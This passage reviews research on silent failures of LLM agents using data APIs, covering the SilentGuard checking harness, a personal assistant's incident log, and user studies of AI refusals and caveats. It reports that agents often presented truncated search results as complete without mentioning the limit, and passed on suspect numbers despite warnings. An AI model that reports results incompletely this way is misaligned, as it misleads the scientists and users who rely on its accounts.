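This includes true but incomplete records as well as wrong results that look right. The researchers sorted failures into seven groups by where they begin.

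| Where the failure begins | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas records a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one |
| A function missing from the API | ChIP-Atlas can compare experiments on its website but not through its API |
| An API that covers only part of a function | AMPSphere's website shows how likely a molecule is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out |
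| A function missing from the wrapper | AMPSphere's API gives totals for the whole database, but no wrapper requests them |
| A wrapper that passes on only part of the data | The BV-BRC wrapper drops scores for the quality of a genome |
| An agent that cannot use the output | None confirmed; an image sent to a text-only model would be one |
| An agent that misreads the output | An agent read a logarithmic score of 500 as a plain count |

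An agent can therefore use only the features that both the API and the wrapper include. A biologist who knows the ChIP-Atlas website would reasonably expect an agent connected to ChIP-Atlas to be able to compare experiments, but the agent cannot.

The researchers had a language model search the documentation for likely failures and write requests to test them. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures, or 46 per cent. Of these, 52 began in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences.

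The researchers tested only cases where they already suspected a failure, so, as they acknowledge, the 46 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents receive bad data. The division between API and wrapper failures is also uncertain because some published labels do not match the definitions. For example, the paper describes a limit on search results in EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, as part of the API but labels it a wrapper failure. The more reliable finding is that most confirmed failures began before the agent received anything, so a better model would not have prevented them.

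Agents can make these failures worse, an effect the researchers call "silent amplification". EMDB holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. If the agent doesn't mention this limit and presents the 1,000 as all the matching entries, a scientist may draw conclusions from a list that is missing most of them. The researchers observed that the agent usually told the user when a tool refused access or was unavailable, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

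### Withholding a result that fails a check

An agent could avoid some of these errors if the harness tested each result before the model saw it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a system built to do this by checking relationships that must hold if the service carried out the request.

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality test. An agent requests the number of tumour samples that passed. The harness sends two more requests, one for tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples. If the service applies the quality filter, the answers are 90, 30 and 120, and the first two add up to the third. If the service ignores the filter, all three answers are 120. The first two then add up to 240 instead of 120, so the harness can detect an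 error without having the right answer.

SilentGuard uses different checks for other requests. If a service returns a list, the harness checks that every record matches the filter. If the service publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses an unknown one. The harness can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. If the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter.

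These checks rest on logic or on the published documentation. SilentGuard can also learn checks from examples, such as that a price is always positive. A learned check may simply be wrong, so the system estimates its false-alarm rate as

1/(*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of correct results on which the check has held without exception. The formula is an old one, the rule of succession, and amounts to adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record. A check that has held 8 times gets an estimate of 1/10, or 10 per cent. One that has held 98 times gets 1/100, or 1 per cent.

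When a result fails a check, the harness sends the request again. If the new result also fails and the estimate is 1 per cent or less, SilentGuard removes the value and reports to the model that it could not verify it. If the estimate is above 1 per cent, SilentGuard keeps the value and adds a warning. The check with 98 successes could therefore block a result, while the one with 8 could only add a warning. In the tests, no learned check had held more than 52 times, so SilentGuard never blocked a result because of a learned check.

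Dip and colleagues set the false-alarm rate to zero for logical checks such as the sum above. That is too low for a live database, where totals can change between requests. Li and colleagues saw a count drop from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 across two calls. The sum can also fail if some records have no value for the filter. It held on all 25 live queries in one of Dip and colleagues' trials and on all 49 correct answers in another, but even with those 74 successes combined, their formula would estimate a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent, slightly too high for a failed check to block a result.

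### Why blocking worked better than warning

Dip and colleagues tested the system on services they had built with deliberate faults and on nine real scientific APIs. For each real API, they changed one filter name in the documentation so that agents would make a mistake the service was known to ignore. The table gives averages for seven openly available models, except for the new faults, for which the harness ran without a model.

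| Test | Protection | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the check was built for | None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| | Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| | Warning, and the model may decline | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| | SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| New kinds of fault | None | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0% |
| | SilentGuard | 24.5% | 19.0% | 56.5% |
| Real APIs, wrong filter name | None | 89.8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
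| | SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Three more capable models, all versions of GPT-5.6, gave wrong answers in 70.2 per cent of runs with faults, and SilentGuard reduced that rate to 0.5 per cent. On tasks without faults, the seven open models were as accurate with SilentGuard as without it.

The warning had only a small effect on whether models reported the suspect number. In a trial of an earlier version, they reported it in 64.4 per cent of the runs with a warning. The warning did affect their stated confidence, which fell sharply, but they still gave the number. Telling them that they could decline greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though the rate still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent depending on the model. A developer who relies on an agent to pass on a tool's warning is therefore taking a considerable risk.

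Warnings can be more effective when the agent has an alternative. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, attached a warning to suspicious results and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools.

SilentGuard succeeded on the built-in faults almost entirely by declining to answer. It also withheld some correct counts, because one fault disrupted the harness's extra requests without affecting the original answer. It did much better on the real APIs, where correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from the simplest check, which rejected the unknown filter name and listed the permitted ones. That check alone left 21.0 per cent of answers wrong, about the same as the full system. Here too, agents recovered when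 they learned what the service supported.

### What the checks cannot catch

Dip and colleagues went through the documentation of 13 public APIs and counted how many operations allow a check based on logic.

| Operation | Number examined | Allow a logical check |
|---|---|---|
| Search or list | 43 | 43 |
| Look up one record by its identifier | 16 | 5 |
| Other reading | 9 | 4 |
| Summary figures | 6 | 5 |
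| Writing or changing data | 5 | 0 |
| Moving between pages of results | 4 | 3 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |

For most lookups, there is nothing to compare the result with. If an agent asks for patient 4821 and the service returns a plausible but outdated record, further requests to the same service may not reveal the problem. After a write, the harness could in principle read the data back to check it, but the researchers did not test this.

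A search can pass every check and still be wrong. A service might match the beginning of a word instead of the whole word, and its totals would still add up. The harness cannot check a filter that the agent did not send. It also has trouble with services that put all the filters into one line of text, because it reads that line as a single valid parameter. On four such services, 29 to 57 per cent of answers remained wrong.

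The student's internship search would probably pass as well. Suppose the service lists 5,000 jobs in Chicago and treats "internship" as a type that no job has. It would find 0 internships and 5,000 other jobs, which add up to the correct total. Changing "internship" to "full_time" would change the count, so the filter would appear to work. Dip and colleagues class a service as behaving correctly when it applies a mistyped value as given, which usually produces zero results, so the silent failures they found in 11 of 15 public APIs don't include this kind. To catch such failures, the harness would need a list of the job types that the service accepts.

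### A production system whose owner noticed first

All of these studies looked for failures on purpose. Wei Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes failures that turned up in daily use of a personal assistant he built and runs. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and sending him an evening digest. Between April and June 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

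Returning an error protects the user only if every later program treats it as an error. In one incident, a damaged character in some text caused a request to fail. The service correctly returned an error, but a script saved the error messages where summaries of a user's notes belonged. Another model, looking for themes in those summaries, found phrases such as "HTTP Error 400" and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine report.

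In the 60-day incident, backups failed because the operating system had denied the backup program access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the commands that Wei Wu used to investigate. Those commands returned nothing, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. It treated blocked access as if there were nothing to find, much as a job-search agent can treat a missing internship category as if there were no internships.

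A person found about 70 per cent of the incidents by noticing something odd in what the assistant had sent, such as a shallow digest or a missing report. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none. This comparison is partly circular, because a problem that the tests caught straight away would never have entered the collection. Still, it shows that a system can pass a large set of tests and have serious failures. Wei Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that his existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance, but that checks he added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring.

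The paper covers one system on one computer over eight weeks, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The system's owner knew what each report should look like and set aside half an hour a week to examine them, which few users would do. He and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper. Failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study are missing from the record.

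## Experiments on how people respond when an AI declines to answer

Wei Wu could recognise a faulty report because he had built the assistant that sent it. Most users have to rely on a message from the tool. "I cannot do this" can save them from a wrong result and from pointless rewording, depending on what they do after reading it. Researchers have mostly asked people how they feel about refusals, but one experiment from 2026 measured whether people took the AI's later advice, and another from the same year had people rate refusals alongside true and false answers. In both, the researchers chose which questions the AI would decline, and it could have answered all of them. The results therefore show how people respond to refusals in general, not whether a refusal helps someone whose request the tool does not support.

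### Withholding advice on financial decisions

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants picked an option, rated their confidence, read a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

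The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed 455, after excluding those who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions. The AI advised 213 of them on every decision. For the other 242, it gave advice on six decisions and displayed only "No advice available." on two, which the researchers picked at random from the third to sixth decisions. The researchers had told this group in the instructions that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful.

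On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. It did this for every participant, and the main measure was how often they switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | Switched when the AI had always advised | Switched when the AI had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

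The effect of the refusals differed significantly between the two rows (p = 0.016), although the fall in the second row could be due to chance. Across all participants, the changes almost cancel out, and about 64 per cent accepted the advice in either case. A company that tested refusals on a mixed group of customers might therefore conclude that they made no difference.

The refusals seem to have kept confident people willing to take the AI's advice, rather than making them more willing. When these people's first choice was wrong and the AI always gave advice, the share who took it fell from 56.7 per cent early in the session to 41.4 per cent later. With refusals, the share went from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the fall without refusals narrowly missed statistical significance.

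Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental effort of weighing up advice, which they say tires people who already trust their own judgement. Confident participants rated this effort at 2.64 out of 5 when the AI always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes declined, while the others rated it at 2.81 in both cases. But Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that lower effort explains only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, which was 15 points before statistical adjustment. They estimate that the rest of the effect is near zero, but their analysis assumes it is the same for both groups. The two groups' results went in opposite directions, so they could have cancelled out.

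The comparison group may also have had reason to lose patience with its AI, which recommended one good option even to people who had already chosen the other. In those cases, the group whose AI declined read "No advice available." The researchers found no sign that people who saw more of these disagreements accepted less advice later. Still, the experiment compares refusals with advice that was sound but sometimes unnecessary, whereas a tool that did not refuse an out-of-scope request would give a wrong result.

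Trust in the AI hardly explains the findings. Participants rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the refusals did not raise these ratings significantly more for confident people than for the others. The refusals did improve the accuracy of confident people's final choices relative to everyone else's (p = 0.036), but this analysis was exploratory and the paper gives no percentages. The AI's advice was also always right, so accepting more of it could never make a choice worse, as it could with an AI that is sometimes wrong.

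### Rating refusals alongside false answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what people think of a refusal when the alternative may be a false answer. They showed 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions each, on subjects such as health, law and technology. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true answer, a false answer and a refusal for every question, and each participant saw one of the three.

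The refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." In two of the five groups, it also gave a reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
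| Few refusals, no reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few refusals, with a reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many refusals, no reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many refusals, with a reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They could partly tell true answers from false ones, rating the false ones 0.82 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale. People can evidently prefer an answer they doubt to a refusal. A company that trains or selects its tools by user satisfaction may therefore end up with fewer refusals and more silent failures.

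Giving a reason made rare refusals more acceptable, but its effect on frequent refusals could be due to chance. Repetition may explain the difference, since people who saw four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. A reason specific to the request, such as "this database has no salary column", might work better for frequent refusals, but the study did not include any.

The refusals did not damage people's opinion of the system as a whole. At the end, the five groups gave similar ratings of its warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and of whether they would use it again. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was slightly lower with two explained refusals (3.21) than with none (3.38). The refusals' low scores are enough to explain this difference, since sixteen responses at 3.38 and two at 1.91 average 3.22.

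Participants also rated the remaining answers as equally accurate whether the system refused often, rarely or never. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically read caution as a sign of discernment. Doing so would have been a mistake in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group. A system that mainly declined questions it would have got wrong might earn more trust over time.

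Participants with a strong preference for definite answers disliked refusals more than others did, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than those that refused. They were also worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so removing refusals to please them would give more wrong answers to users who are less likely to notice them.

Participants only rated the answers and could not reword a question or look elsewhere. The study measured how accurate the answers seemed, not whether people ended up with correct information.

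### Reasons and alternatives

Earlier work had shown that wording affects how people feel about a refusal. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else and one that expressed an opinion. It tested them in two studies, one about a model's technical limits and the other about company policy. People found the brief denial the most frustrating and rated it lowest for usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. They generally liked the diverting style. The study of technical limits is closer to out-of-scope requests than most later work, but it too measured perceptions.

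Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of responses on 480 people, each of whom judged eight. The study used requests that a chat assistant might decline for safety reasons. For example, participants imagined wanting classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to offend people. They then read a prepared response and rated it on measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the assistant again.

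People rated full answers highest and bare refusals lowest. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information fell in between, and those that gave a reason scored slightly higher, especially on transparency. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues call it, was the best-rated way of withholding an answer. It reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

However, partial compliance would be a bad model for an out-of-scope warning. The paper defines it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and is never presented as a refusal. That may be a reasonable way to withhold dangerous details without accusing anyone. But if a charting tool responded to a request for a ratio with a related chart and no comment, as ChartGPT probably did, the user would have no reason to stop rewording the request. Ratings given right after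 one response cannot capture this wasted effort.

The alternatives in the experiment were also less useful than those a data tool could offer. The model refusal offered "general resources" on a safer topic, while a data tool can often suggest a specific calculation that brings the user closer to what she wanted.

### Results that come with a caveat

A tool can also show its result with a caveat. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, run in 2023, on phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The table gives estimated averages.

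| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's unclear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person caveat raised accuracy by nine percentage points, while the effect of the impersonal one could be due to chance. Neither noticeably changed the time people took. The first-person caveat lowered people's willingness to rely on the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but not their belief that it was competent and honest. It reduced the harm done by an unreliable assistant, but people who saw it still did no better than those who had no AI.

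Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested warnings on an assistant that answers questions using documents. When an answer contained serious invented content, people who saw warnings tailored to the answer were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw no warning. For milder errors, the figures were 89 and 64 per cent. People who saw a standard warning did worse than those who saw tailored ones.

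Labels that describe a whole system appear to be weaker than tailored warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on assistants that flatter their users. A detailed label about the flattery changed how people saw the assistant but did not reliably make them less open to its advice. A label that only disclosed that the assistant was an AI had neither effect. An out-of-scope caveat would be more like the tailored warnings, because it concerns a particular result.

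People may also be more likely to act on a warning that gives them something to do. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that checks the work of AI systems for data analysis. In its user study, two interfaces used the same method to detect problems, but people fixed 2.8 problems on average with one and 0.8 with the other. They asked for revisions seven times after warnings about method, such as a model tested on only one split of the data, but only twice after warnings about how the system had interpreted the data. The paper attributes this difference to the obvious fixes that came with warnings about method. A warning that an operation does not exist offers no fix within the tool unless it also names another way to get the answer.

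Users can sometimes find signs that an answer is wrong without a warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared AI answers. Adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. People also agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. One contradictory answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

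These cues have limits. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the wrong answers, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still accepted these answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. More importantly, a result that answers a different question from the one asked can be consistent and correctly sourced. The shop manager's figure of 3 is the average of the returns column, and a link to that column would confirm it.

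### Four messages for one request

The shop manager's tool could have responded to her request for the ratio of returns to sales in any of these ways:

- **Bare refusal:** "I can't answer that."
- **Refusal with a reason:** "I can't answer that because I can't divide one column by another."
- **Refusal with the nearest supported request:** "I can't answer that, but I can give you the average daily returns and average daily sales for March."
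- **Result with a caveat:** "3. This is the average number of returns per day, not a ratio."

No experiment has compared all four for an out-of-scope request. The next table shows how far the existing studies go.

| Comparison | How people rated the messages | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal and refusal with a reason | The reason did better in Zheng and colleagues' study, and in Nahar and colleagues' when refusals were rare | Not tested |
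| Bare refusal and refusal with an alternative | The alternative did better, but it was not a specific supported request | Not tested |
| Reason and alternative | The reason did slightly better for safety refusals | Not tested |
| Refusal and result with a caveat | Not tested | Not tested |
| Result with and without a caveat | People were less willing to rely on a system that said "I'm not sure" | Caveats made people more accurate when the AI was often wrong |

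Wolczynski and colleagues tested only one wording and compared it with useful advice, so their experiment does not fill the gaps in the last column. They note that people might react differently if the AI expressed uncertainty or gave no explanation.

This evidence is fairly strong against the bare refusal, which gets poor ratings and leaves the manager unable to tell whether another wording would work. The choice among the other three has to rest more on reasoning. Giving a reason lets her know to stop rewording, and giving the two averages lets her work out the ratio herself. A message that combined them would do both but would be longer. Offering only an alternative is riskier, because she might think the figures are the closest available answer and not realise that she still has to divide.

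The caveat in the example is much clearer than "I'm not sure" because it states what the number means. But the screen still shows a wrong answer to her question. She may copy the 3 into a report without the caveat, and her colleagues would have no warning. Showing a result makes more sense when it is useful in its own right, like the allergy count in PremiseSQL.

### When warnings are often wrong

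All of this assumes that the warning is correct. The forecasts from PremiseSQL showed that many warnings would be wrong, and people who see enough false warnings may stop reading them. No experiment seems to have given people repeated false out-of-scope warnings and then tested whether they ignored a correct one.

Research in related fields gives reason to expect that frequent warnings will tire users. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on software that advises doctors, where large numbers of alerts caused fatigue and made doctors much less likely to accept them. The problem is also known in computer security, where a 2016 paper cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is titled *From Warning to Wallpaper*. But those alerts interrupt people who are busy with something else, whereas an out-of-scope warning responds to a request the user has just made. The user may be more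 likely to read it, and also more annoyed if it is wrong.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found evidence that people overlook standard AI disclaimers. Todkar surveyed 52 people, who read short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For passages about AI, the average rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 does not support this claim, and the ratings are not a usable measure because people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer they never saw. The survey also did not vary how often people had seen the warning before.

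The two larger experiments from 2026 come closer because every refusal in them was needless, in that the AI had a sound answer available. In Nahar and colleagues' study, doubling the number of refusals from two to four did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, two needless refusals out of eight did not discourage confident people from taking later advice. However, participants could not tell that the refusals were needless. A user who rewords a declined request and then gets a correct answer can tell, and learns that ignoring a warning can be worthwhile. Both experiments also lasted only about 15 minutes.

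No study appears to have measured how long people take to notice that a request is unsupported, with and without a warning. The closest evidence is the untimed search by two ChartGPT users. This time matters in deciding whether a pre-check is worthwhile. The PremiseSQL forecast has 34 correct warnings and 165 false ones. If each false warning took 20 seconds of the user's time, each correct one would have to save about 97 seconds to make up for it. The check could still be worthwhile if it prevented serious mistakes.

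An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would give participants tasks to do in a charting or spreadsheet tool, a few of them impossible, and randomly assign each person one of the four messages or none. They would record how long participants kept rewording their requests, whether they found another way to finish, and whether they submitted a wrong result. Giving some participants several false warnings first would show how many it takes before people disregard a true one.
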